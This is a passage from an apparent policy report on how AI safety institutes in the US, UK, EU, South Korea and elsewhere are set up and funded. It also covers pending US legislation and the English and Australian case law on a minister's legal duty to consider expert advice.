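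The decision formally came from CAISI's own department. CAISI appears to have tested the model a few days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Transformer nevertheless concludes that the evaluations had little influence, and attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president. According to Transformer, Politico listed Lutnick, Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several White House aides among the officials who weighed in at first, but not Fall. He held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the order.

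Two other reports support this account but don't establish how much CAISI's findings counted. Officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blamed fast-moving technology and personality clashes for a "blunt instrument being hastily deployed". They also resented Anthropic for publicly dismissing a report by Amazon and for choosing an outside expert they considered a partisan Democrat. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) names Bessent, Cairncross, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council among the main players. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

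This is fairly good evidence that CAISI's advice did not drive the decision. It doesn't prove that officials ignored the advice, because the findings could have reached them through Lutnick or an unreported briefing. The evidence on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is weaker, because only Transformer reports that the administration delayed the model and then approved it with CAISI only marginally involved.

### The bills to give CAISI a statute

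H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has progressed furthest. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June. The table compares CAISI's present position with the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which replaced the original bill.

| | CAISI today | CAISI under H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The Commerce Department can close it | The department must maintain it within NIST for five years |
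| Mandate | The administration sets it | The act lists duties, including tests of American and foreign models, security research and support for voluntary standards |
| Director | The department chooses, with no deadline | The department must appoint a qualified person within three months |
| Funding | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, plus a loan | $20 million a year authorised for fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
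| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Publication | Officials reportedly halted it in June 2026 | The director may publish evaluations, within limits |
| White House discussions | By invitation | The White House must include the director in interagency processes on AI policy |
| Duty on officials to consider or answer findings | None | None |

The bill would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, though one clause at the end still uses the old name. The bill expressly denies the director any power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. The centre would have to consult the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, but they would not have to consult it. The Commerce Secretary would have to report each year to two congressional committees on the centre's budget and goals, and on any emerging AI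 capabilities that might affect national security. Those committees could ask questions about the report but would not have to respond to it.

Of the bill's provisions, the clause on White House discussions comes closest to a duty to consider advice. The director would have a right to take part in "any interagency process" on AI policy convened by the president's office, and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. Under such a clause, Fall would have had a good claim to join the first discussions of Mythos. But a president who settled the matter by telephone with a few trusted advisers might not be convening an interagency process, and officials who did invite the director could disregard the director's advice.

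The bill would leave decisions about publication to the director, "as the Director determines appropriate", which would make an instruction like the one in June harder to defend legally. But it gives the director no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so a director who published against the administration's wishes could soon lose the job. NIST's internal review would also apply where practicable, and the centre would need a developer's consent to publish information from that developer.

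Another sentence in the confidentiality clause could reduce CAISI's influence. If a developer gave the centre information, no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. This would encourage companies to share more, because they would not be giving evidence to a regulator. But the government might learn of a danger through a voluntary test and be unable to use the company's information to restrict the model. The text does not make clear whether CAISI's own test results count as information the company provided.

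Supporters of the bill wanted more money for it. Obernolte proposed $100 million a year and called the $20 million figure "insufficient", then withdrew his amendment. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured an increase but did not want to endanger the bill. According to Transformer, a House rule capped the figure at a level set by the Appropriations Committee. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

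Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap of 15 on the technical experts the department could hire under special pay rules. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* records that members did add work on standards for AI agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on AI systems that carry out AI research.

Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Senate's own proposal, the Future of AI Innovation Act, on 26 February 2026. An earlier version cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, the bill would write CAISI into law and have NIST develop voluntary standards, build teams to attack and defend AI systems, and create tools for detecting synthetic content. It would also widen federal powers to hire AI experts and bar entities controlled by foreign adversaries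 from NIST's resources. The bill focuses on research and standards, and MeriTalk mentions no duty on officials to consider CAISI's findings.

The Great American AI Act was more ambitious. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft of nearly 270 pages on 4 June. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Large developers would have had to publish frameworks for managing their models' risks and hire a licensed outside auditor to check compliance. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI would have certified the auditors and received their reports.

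Those reports would have given CAISI information without relying on developers' goodwill. One section of the draft would also have moved CAISI out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would have had authority over the auditors but not over the developers, who could have rejected an auditor's recommendations. None of the published descriptions of the draft mentions a duty on ministers or agencies to respond to CAISI. The draft would also have blocked many state laws on AI development, and it lost Democratic support as a result.

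Another bill before the U.S. Congress, the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), opens with a section on CAISI. Legislators from both parties evidently want CAISI to exist in law. They have put much less effort into deciding what happens after it reports a problem, although Congress has required agencies in other fields to respond to their expert advisers.

### From the committee vote to December 2026

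The Great American AI Act was split into separate bills so that each could go to the right committee. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills approved by the Science Committee had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December. The main safety provisions had gone into the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which was still waiting for a hearing in another committee.

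The White House meanwhile took steps that needed no legislation. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". A voluntary accord cannot give CAISI legal powers, and Clayton has no statutory duty to consider CAISI's findings.

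The elections on 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse and need reintroducing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. A more sympathetic Congress could revive H.R. 9363 quickly, since no committee member voted against it, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

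### Why AISI seems to have more influence

Britain's AISI, like the American centre, was not established by statute, but Transformer judges it more influential within its own government than the American centre is in Washington. AISI contributes to regulatory work and cooperates closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Observers attribute its influence to its funding, staff and access to decision-makers.

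Transformer, which counts the loan, puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Larger budgets pay for more tests, and the difference may show in the documents that developers publish with their models. The documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. But developers choose what to include, and CAISI may have given them findings that were classified or that it could not publish.

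A lack of funding explains the events of June less well. CAISI had apparently tested the model before the export order, so a shortage of tests was not the obstacle. With a budget of $100 million, Fall would have had more evidence to present but still no place in the discussions.

Staffing, as an explanation, has the same limits. AISI employs more than three times as many people as CAISI, though Transformer also reports that CAISI has some of the best technical talent in Washington. Leadership turnover must have hurt CAISI, since three people led it between April and July. But AISI also had an interim director, appointed in September 2025, who came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, with useful contacts in government.

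Closeness to decision-makers is the explanation that best fits the evidence. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. CAISI's director reports through the head of NIST to the Commerce Secretary, who had to compete for influence himself. CAISI's place on the organisation chart was only part of the problem, because the Commerce Department signed the export order. Fall also lacked the personal standing that Bessent and Wiles had with the president, and the White House's treatment of Burns had already shown that it did not trust everyone the centre might want to hire.

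Some House members have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War Department, partly because the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department could offer supercomputers and national security expertise. A move might bring CAISI closer to officials who need its tests, but it would not by itself bring its director closer to the president.

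The comparison may also overstate AISI's influence. Most of the influence credited to it comes from finding flaws, helping developers fix them and warning British organisations. According to one peer, Anthropic released its models in June despite AISI's findings. CAISI looks weak partly because its government took a much larger decision, to force those models off the market, and powerful officials wanted to control it. Nobody knows whether AISI's advice would have prevailed in the same situation. Transformer itself doubts that copying the British arrangement would work in Washington.

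## How are such institutes set up in other countries?

The European Union and South Korea have both passed AI laws that refer to their institutes. Other governments appear to have relied on administrative decisions, as Britain and the United States did. Even in the EU and South Korea, the institutes opened before the laws were in force.

### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office through its own *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which put the office inside the department responsible for digital policy. Negotiators had agreed on the outline of the AI Act the month before, and the Commission wanted staff to start preparing before the text was final. It moved officials in from elsewhere in the department and paid for outside staff and running costs from an existing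 EU funding programme. According to the preamble, the Commission may revise the decision once the Act is adopted.

The office's tasks include developing tests for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, watching for unforeseen risks and investigating possible breaches of the rules. It must also support faster development and use of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness. The office therefore has a conflict between promoting the industry and policing it. Some American legislators see the same conflict in CAISI's place in the Commerce Department.

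The AI Act added legal powers without making the AI Office a separate body. It defines the office as a function of the Commission and treats any reference to the office as a reference to the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90* page. The Commission could therefore rename the office or move it to another department without asking the EU's legislators, but the Commission would keep its powers and duties under the Act. This avoids the problem Lord Clement-Jones faced when he drafted powers for AISI, which ministers could close at any time.

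Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine a company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and if the answers are inadequate, the AI Office may carry out its own evaluation of the model.

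AISI and CAISI can do none of this without a developer's consent. The Commission can, but it has to be willing to use its powers, and it is under pressure from both sides. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that researchers and civil-society groups urged it to act "with confidence and resolve". President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which has to deal with such threats, so it cannot easily ignore them.

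### The scientific panel

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. The Commission appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, almost a year after calling for applications, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They advise on testing methods and on which models carry systemic risk, the Act's term for risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. They may also carry out evaluations for the Commission.

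The members serve renewable two-year terms. They may not work for an AI provider, and the Act forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and gives the Commission a good deal of influence over the panel. The Commission chooses the members and, after hearing the panel's recommendation, the chair. The AI Office, which receives the panel's warnings, runs the secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre, and the secretariat must agree to the panel's rules of procedure.

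### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. Article 90 of the Act and the implementing regulation lay down the procedure:

1. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.
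2. Any member may start preparing an alert without waiting for a request from the Commission. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing to gather evidence.
3. A simple majority of the panel's members must approve the alert. With 60 members, that means 31 votes.
4. The alert must name a point of contact at the developer, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant.
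5. The AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide whether to use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or ask the developer to take measures. It has two weeks from receiving a complete alert.
6. If the office decides to act, it must first inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented. The secretariat then appoints three panel members to advise on the measures. If the office decides not to act, it must close the alert.

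The office must by law read every alert, but it has wide discretion over the outcome. Article 90, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. This amounts to a duty to consider the panel's warning by a deadline.

The office can also extend the deadline by asking for more information at any time before it decides, because the alert does not count as complete until the panel has supplied that information. The regulation does not limit how often the office may do this. The extra time could lead to a better decision in an honest dispute about evidence, but an office that wanted to avoid a decision could also use these requests to delay one.

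The regulation also does not require the AI Office to explain why it has closed an alert. It does require the office to give reasons in two neighbouring procedures, when it refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help and when it turns down the panel's request that the Commission obtain documents from a developer. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights places a general duty on the administration to give reasons for its decisions, but no court is known to have decided whether that duty covers closing an alert.

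A request for a developer's documents must come from a rapporteur, a member whom the Commission's side has appointed to lead a task, and needs the support of at least a third of the panel (20 of its 60 members). If the developer hands the documents over, only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, of whom there are normally two, may see them. An alert based on confidential documents would still need 31 votes, so most of those voting would have to rely on their colleagues' account of the evidence. Wider access would make leaks more likely, which might make developers less candid.

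Members also have a financial reason to wait for requests from the AI Office. The Commission pays them for leading or contributing to tasks the office has requested, but the regulation provides no fee for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. Those alerts are the most likely to raise something the office has overlooked, yet the sixty members are specialists with other jobs and may not have much unpaid time to prepare them.

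No alert from the panel is publicly known. In October 2026 Virkkunen defended the EU's ability to deal with AI systems that escape control and mentioned the panel's recommendations, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report. The report does not mention an alert, and whether the panel issued one between then and December is unconfirmed.

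The lack of reports is weak evidence that the panel has stayed silent. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they contain trade secrets or other protected information. This requirement does not expressly cover alerts or the office's decisions to close them. The panel could in principle have sent an alert that the office considered and closed without the public finding out.

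The procedure is also new. The alert provisions applied only from 2 August 2026, so the panel existed but could not yet issue an alert about the models involved when AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. That incident would have been a good test of the procedure, because it concerned identifiable models and a risk that experts had long predicted.

Outside experts can send an alert to a regulator, but the AI Office's own engineers have no comparable right. If they find a dangerous capability, they report it up through the Commission's hierarchy, and the commissioners have no special duty to respond. AISI's staff are in much the same position, except that the Commission can take action against the developer and AISI cannot.

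### South Korea

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024. It belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory. The National Assembly passed the law that now covers the institute, usually called the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act provides for the country's AI safety institute, but published summaries describe its effect differently. The introduction to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the law as establishing a safety research institute. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the act called on the science minister to "establish, designate, or operate" several bodies, including the institute.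 The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, refers more cautiously to a "legal foundation" for the institute's operations.

Article 12 appears to allow the minister to run an institute but not require it, though this is unconfirmed. A minister required to run the institute would need the National Assembly's consent to close it, but one who is only allowed to run it could stop without changing the act. In that case, the institute would have a legal basis for its work, and perhaps a stronger claim to funding, but little protection against a hostile government.

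The executive also controls much of the detail, because it can adjust how the institute works by decree, without a new act of the Assembly. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation* records that the science ministry consulted in November and December 2025 on a draft decree covering the institute's designation and operation. The final decree took effect with the act, and the government amended it in July 2026.

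The act gives its enforcement powers to the ministry. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that the ministry can inspect a company's premises, compel it to submit data and order it to stop breaking the rules. Fines are capped at 30 million won, or about $21,000, which is very little for a large developer. Companies whose systems were trained with more than a set amount of computation must assess and reduce the risks, and send the results to the ministry. The institute's engineers would be well qualified to check those results, but the ministry would decide how to respond to any problems they found.

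The Korea AI Safety Institute's advice could end up in binding rules. *AI Safety Policy*, a page on the institute's website, lists work with the safety and trust subcommittee of the National AI Committee, a body under the president that has since become the National AI Strategy Committee. Under the act, companies that provide AI for sensitive uses such as health care and energy must follow any further safety requirements the committee sets. But no published account of the act mentions a duty on the committee or the ministry to ask for the institute's advice, consider it or answer it.

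The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, has called for a stronger Article 12. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) proposes that the institute should test AI systems that companies have already deployed in important sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. ITIF argues that oversight should depend on how systems perform, because training computation is a poor guide to risk. Published findings would also make it harder for the ministry to ignore a problem, even without a duty to respond. The institute could presumably test publicly available systems already, but a hospital or bank would not have to admit the institute's staff.

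The government may soon have to take a position on such proposals. In 2026 the science ministry began an early review of the act with industry, academics and civil society, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*. It is unconfirmed whether the review will look at Article 12.

The Korean statute has so far protected the institute's name better than its priorities. In *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025), the head of the Korean institute confirmed that the international network of institutes dropped "safety" from its title after British-led calls for a change. The Korean act, as amended in January 2026, still has an article headed "AI Safety Institute" in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English table of contents (KLRI, 2026). Renaming the Korean institute in law would take another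 amendment, whereas Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AISI with a written statement.

The institute's focus could shift without any amendment. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, had already described a general move among institutes from theoretical threats towards security risks such as malicious use, in an interview for *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025). He also expected a sharp increase in funding for 2026, which he planned to spend on more testing. The institute needed the money because it was small. It had begun with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to reach about 30, when AISI had about 130, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation*. The increase came after the act had passed but before it took effect, so the law may have helped secure the money, though Kim's remarks do not establish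 that.

### Japan

Japan's government set up its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency overseen by the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The agency has its own statute and legal personality, but the institute was created by administrative decision. The institute is further from ministers than AISI because its host is not a ministry.

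The AI law Japan passed in 2025 is mainly meant to promote the technology. The Cabinet Office's official outline, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案要綱*, gives the law's aim as the planned promotion of AI research, development and use. The law provides for basic principles, a national plan and an AI Strategy Headquarters to coordinate policy across the government.

The law appears not to name the institute, although this is unconfirmed. The government can still give the institute tasks through the national plan, but a later government can remove them by revising the plan. The headquarters, which the Prime Minister leads, is the obvious recipient of the institute's advice, but it has no known duty to consider that advice.

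### Canada, Australia, India, Singapore, France and China

These six governments placed their institutes in quite different host bodies. The descriptions below cover how each institute was originally set up. We have not confirmed whether any of them changed during 2026 or whether any later statute was passed.

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 within Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, with C$50 million over five years. The institute studies the risks of advanced AI and advises the federal government. Some of its research goes through the National Research Council, a federal laboratory, and some through CIFAR, a research charity that funds academics. A bill to regulate AI lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued, so the institute began its work without a federal AI law to help enforce.

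Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and planned to open it in early 2026 inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institute is meant to test new systems, share information about their risks and advise ministers and regulators on where existing laws fall short. This advisory role resembles the British approach of leaving AI to sector regulators, but adds a central team to point out what they might miss.

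India's institute, announced in January 2025, is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a spending programme under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The ministry chose a "hub and spoke" arrangement, in which universities and other partners do much of the research. Government guidelines from November 2025 make the institute a technical adviser to a group of senior officials who coordinate AI policy. Guidelines of this kind set out who should advise whom, but they do not create a legal duty to consider the advice.

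In 2024 Singapore designated an existing organisation, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The centre researches ways to test AI and make it safer, and works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency responsible for digital policy. A university host can hire researchers easily and gives them some academic freedom. But the government could presumably withdraw the designation, or pay another centre to do the work.

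France likewise avoided creating a new legal entity. Its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI, announced in January 2025, coordinates four existing organisations: the national cyber security agency, a computer science institute, a measurement and testing laboratory and a government team that analyses digital platforms. The Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat steers it together with the economy ministry's enterprise department. This places French evaluators close to the Prime Minister, as AISI's move to the Cabinet Office did for British ones. The European Commission holds the power to compel developers of general-purpose models, including French ones such as Mistral.

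China's counterpart fits the definition of an AI safety institute least well. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a coalition of universities, laboratories and state-linked research bodies that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It represents Chinese work on AI safety abroad and brings domestic experts together. Its founding instrument and its formal relationship with the government are unconfirmed. The authorities, not the association, enforce China's binding rules for AI services. Some of the association's members advise officials separately, so its lack of legal standing may be a poor measure of how much influence Chinese experts have.

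### How the arrangements compare

In the table, "none known" means that published accounts mention no such power or duty, not that an official text rules one out.

| Country | Host | Legal basis | Powers over companies | Duty on government to consider its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Cabinet Office | Administrative | None | None |
| United States | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Administrative, with bills pending in Congress | None | None |
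| European Union | European Commission | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act | Yes, as part of the Commission: information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and fines | None known for the AI Office's own advice; the office must evaluate the scientific panel's alerts |
| South Korea | ETRI, a government-funded laboratory | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act; whether it obliges the minister is unconfirmed | None known; the science ministry enforces the act | None known |
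| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Administrative; the 2025 act appears not to name the institute (unconfirmed) | None known | None known |
| Canada | Federal industry department | Administrative | None known | None known |
| Australia | Federal industry department | Administrative | None known | None known |
| India | Electronics and IT ministry, with university partners | Administrative, under a spending programme | None known | None known |
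| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation of an existing centre | None known | None known |
| France | Prime Minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Administrative, with no separate legal entity | None known; the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models | None known |
| China | Coalition of research institutions | Unconfirmed | None known | None known |

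Governments have put their institutes in ministries, laboratories, a university and the offices around a prime minister. The choice of host has made no visible difference to whether ministers must consider an institute's advice (see the last column). Even in South Korea, where legislators wrote the institute into law, ministers have no known duty to consider its findings.

Legislators who created powers over developers gave them to the authority that already governed the field. In South Korea, this separates testing from enforcement. In the EU, the AI Office does both, so there are fewer steps between a worrying test result and an order to the developer. This also makes a duty to consider the AI Office's advice less necessary, at least for decisions it can take itself.

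The table shows only one known legal duty to consider expert warnings, which the AI Office owes to the scientific panel. Legislators may find it easier to write such a duty for outsiders. The panel's members do not work for the Commission, so without a formal procedure they would have no guarantee of an answer. An institute's staff usually work for the government they advise, so legislators may assume that ministers will listen to them.

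## What must a minister do when the law says to consider advice?

English and Australian courts do not appear to have ruled yet on how a minister treated advice from an AI safety institute. The rules come from cases about schools, hospitals, an airport and a uranium deposit. Judges apply them in judicial review, where they examine whether a minister made a decision lawfully, not whether it was wise. If the decision was unlawful, they can quash (cancel) it or order the minister to carry out a legal duty.

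A hypothetical case shows how much difference each grade of duty would make. Suppose Parliament has given a minister the power to postpone the release of an AI model on security grounds. (Without such a power, a court would have hardly any decision to review.) A developer plans to release a model in ten days. The institute tests it and warns the minister that the model gives material help with cyber attacks. The minister declines to postpone the release.

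### When no specific duty applies

Ministers have to inform themselves before they decide, even if no act mentions advice. The leading case is *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC*, decided by the House of Lords in 1976. A newly elected Conservative council wanted to keep five grammar schools that its Labour predecessors had planned to abolish. The Education Secretary could overrule the council only if he was satisfied that it was acting unreasonably. He ordered it to carry out the old plan, relying partly on claims about staffing and building work that the courts rejected. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. He concluded that the minister had not asked the right question, and the council won.

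Later judges have read this duty narrowly. According to *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*, a court should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought that its inquiries had given it the necessary information. The public body decides how to inquire and how deeply. A minister who had received the institute's warning would easily meet this standard, but one who had only heard a rumour of the warning and refused to ask for it might not.

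A minister can be informed of something without having to take it into account. An act can require ministers to consider something, forbid them to consider it, or leave the choice to them. Ministers can usually choose whether to consider expert advice. In *Findlay* (1985), the Home Secretary had tightened parole policy without first consulting the Parole Board, which advised him on releasing prisoners. The House of Lords held that the act did not oblige him to consult the board about a change of policy. The Lords also approved a statement by the New Zealand judge Cooke that a decision is not invalid merely because many people, "including the court itself", would have considered something the decision-maker did not.

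Cooke allowed an exception for matters so obviously material that Parliament must have intended the minister to consider them. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court explained how narrow this exception is, in a case that Friends of the Earth and others brought against the government's policy statement supporting a third runway at Heathrow. They argued that the Transport Secretary had failed to take proper account of the Paris Agreement on climate change. The court held that ministers need not work through every consideration that might be relevant and decide to discount it. Leaving one out is unlawful only if doing so was irrational, which is very hard to prove. A minister who does think about an optional consideration may also give it no weight, as long as that is rational.

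The Transport Secretary had considered the Paris Agreement and concluded that Britain's existing carbon targets covered it for the time being. His officials had taken this view from the government's statutory climate advisers, and the court said his assessment "cannot be faulted". Expert advice can therefore protect a minister who follows it, even where the law allowed the minister to disregard it.

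Australian judges use a similar test. According to Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' summary of *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986), they look at whether the act that gives the minister the power requires the minister to consider a particular factor, either expressly or by implication from the act's subject matter, scope and purpose.

Without a specific duty to consider the advice, the minister in the example may lawfully decline to act. A judge might find it irrational for a minister with a power to protect security to refuse to look at a specific warning from the government's own testers. But the minister would face much less legal risk if she read the warning and gave it no weight, provided she had some rational basis, such as a belief that criminals already have equally good tools. No rule would require her to write anything down, though a dated note would help her if someone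 sued. The court would most likely dismiss the claim.

### The duty to consult

A duty to consult usually comes from a statute. The common law (law made by judges) imposes no general duty to consult people whom a measure may affect, although a promise or an established practice can create one. Lord Reed made this point in *Moseley* (2014), in which the UK Supreme Court set out what a lawful consultation involves.

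The London borough of Haringey had lost some of its government funding for council tax relief for poorer residents. The law required it to consult on a new scheme, and it sent a document to 36,000 households. The document treated a cut in relief as settled and asked only how to share it out. The council could have raised council tax, cut services or used its reserves, but the document did not mention these options or explain why the council had rejected them. The court held that this omission made the consultation unlawful.

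The judges also endorsed four requirements from an earlier case about school closures. An authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage. It must give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently and allow them adequate time to do so. It must conscientiously take the responses into account before it finalises the decision. Because of this last requirement, a duty to consult already includes a modest duty to consider the responses, and a minister who asks for advice but does not read it has breached the duty to consult.

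How much an authority must explain depends partly on whom it consults. The court thought that local councils could respond to a less detailed proposal than the public could. An institute that had just tested the model would need little explanation beyond what the minister was inclined to do and why.

The time allowed could also be short. In *Lee and Others v. Department of Education and Science* (1967), the Queen's Bench Division held that less than five days was too little time for people involved in running a grammar school to comment on a change that would open it to a comprehensive intake. But an institute that already has its test results could give useful advice within a day or two, so a two-day deadline would probably be lawful when the release is ten days away.

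The minister would therefore act lawfully if she told the institute on the second day that she was inclined not to intervene, read its reply on the fourth and then declined to intervene. Her department should keep the request, the reply and evidence that she saw the reply before deciding. If she declined first and asked for advice afterwards, a court could quash her refusal and require her to consult properly and decide again. The unsolicited warning might not prevent this, because the institute would have had no chance to respond to her reasons for doing nothing.

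In a 2018 case about a Welsh wind farm, the Court of Appeal said that a decision-maker can be expected to give significant weight to the advice of an expert national agency, but may depart from it for cogent reasons. The agency in that case, Natural Resources Wales, had a formal role under conservation law. A court might expect ministers to treat an AI safety institute's advice the same way, especially if an act named the institute as a consultee.

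### The duty to have regard

If a minister has a duty to have regard to advice, deciding without considering it is unlawful. The main disputes are about what counts as considering it.

The clearest statement of what it means to consider something comes from the High Court of Australia's *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022). A man born in Sudan had lost his visa after a 12-month prison sentence for assault. He was allowed to argue against the cancellation, and he wrote that he would face persecution, torture and death if Australia returned him to South Sudan. The court held that the official deciding his case had to "read, identify, understand and evaluate" what he had written.

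He still lost. The official had put off deciding whether Australia owed him protection because he could apply for a separate visa that existed for that purpose, and the court accepted this as one lawful way to deal with his argument. He applied for that visa in September 2018 and was in immigration detention for the two years until the government refused it.

A minister might likewise leave the institute's warning to a later review. This would probably fail in the example, because no other official would decide the matter before the release. It could succeed if another authority had the power to block the release in time.

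The Australian judges did not want the duty to let courts review whether a decision was right. Lower courts had described proper consideration with phrases such as "active intellectual process". Aisles, a legal blog, quotes the judges' warning that such phrases could become "a kind of general warrant" for judges to examine the merits of any decision.

Ministers rarely read technical reports in full, and the law does not require them to. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986), an Australian minister had to decide whether to grant land to its traditional Aboriginal owners. The act required him to consider a commissioner's comments on any harm the grant would do to others. A mining company had found uranium there and had told earlier ministers that the commissioner's report understated what it stood to lose. Officials left the company's claim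 out of their summary for the new minister, who accepted the commissioner's recommendation without knowing about the claim. One judge said that a minister may reasonably rely on a summary. But if the summary omits an important fact that the minister is bound to consider, the minister has failed to consider it. The court held the decision invalid.

English judges take a similar view. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal refused to treat a minister as knowing everything that officials knew. In the example, a forty-page report from the institute might reach the minister as one line about "some cyber concerns". She would then not have considered the advice itself, and her refusal could be challenged even though she had acted in good faith.

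The most detailed English guidance comes from the public sector equality duty, which requires authorities to have "due regard" to aims such as eliminating discrimination. Although these are aims rather than advice, the cases address the same question of what a minister must do to consider something. In *Brown* (2008), which concerned post office closures, the High Court held that decision-makers must know about the duty and fulfil it before and while they decide, "in substance, with rigour and with an open mind". They cannot satisfy it by justifying the decision afterwards. The government had met that standard, and the claimant lost.

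In *Bracking* (2013), the Court of Appeal quashed a decision by the minister for disabled people to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped severely disabled people to live at home. The court ruled against her because the papers did not show that officials had given her a clear picture of how badly the closure could affect some recipients. In an extract reproduced by the Legal Action Group, a legal charity, the court describes a record of the steps taken as important evidence that a decision-maker has met the duty. The government made a fuller assessment and decided in 2014 to close the fund anyway, and a second legal challenge failed.

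A court can quash a minister's decision because of a missing record alone. The Estates Gazette reports a case in which a minister had approved the compulsory purchase of three eighteenth-century houses in London. The judge quashed the approval because nothing showed that the minister had taken a material consideration into account.

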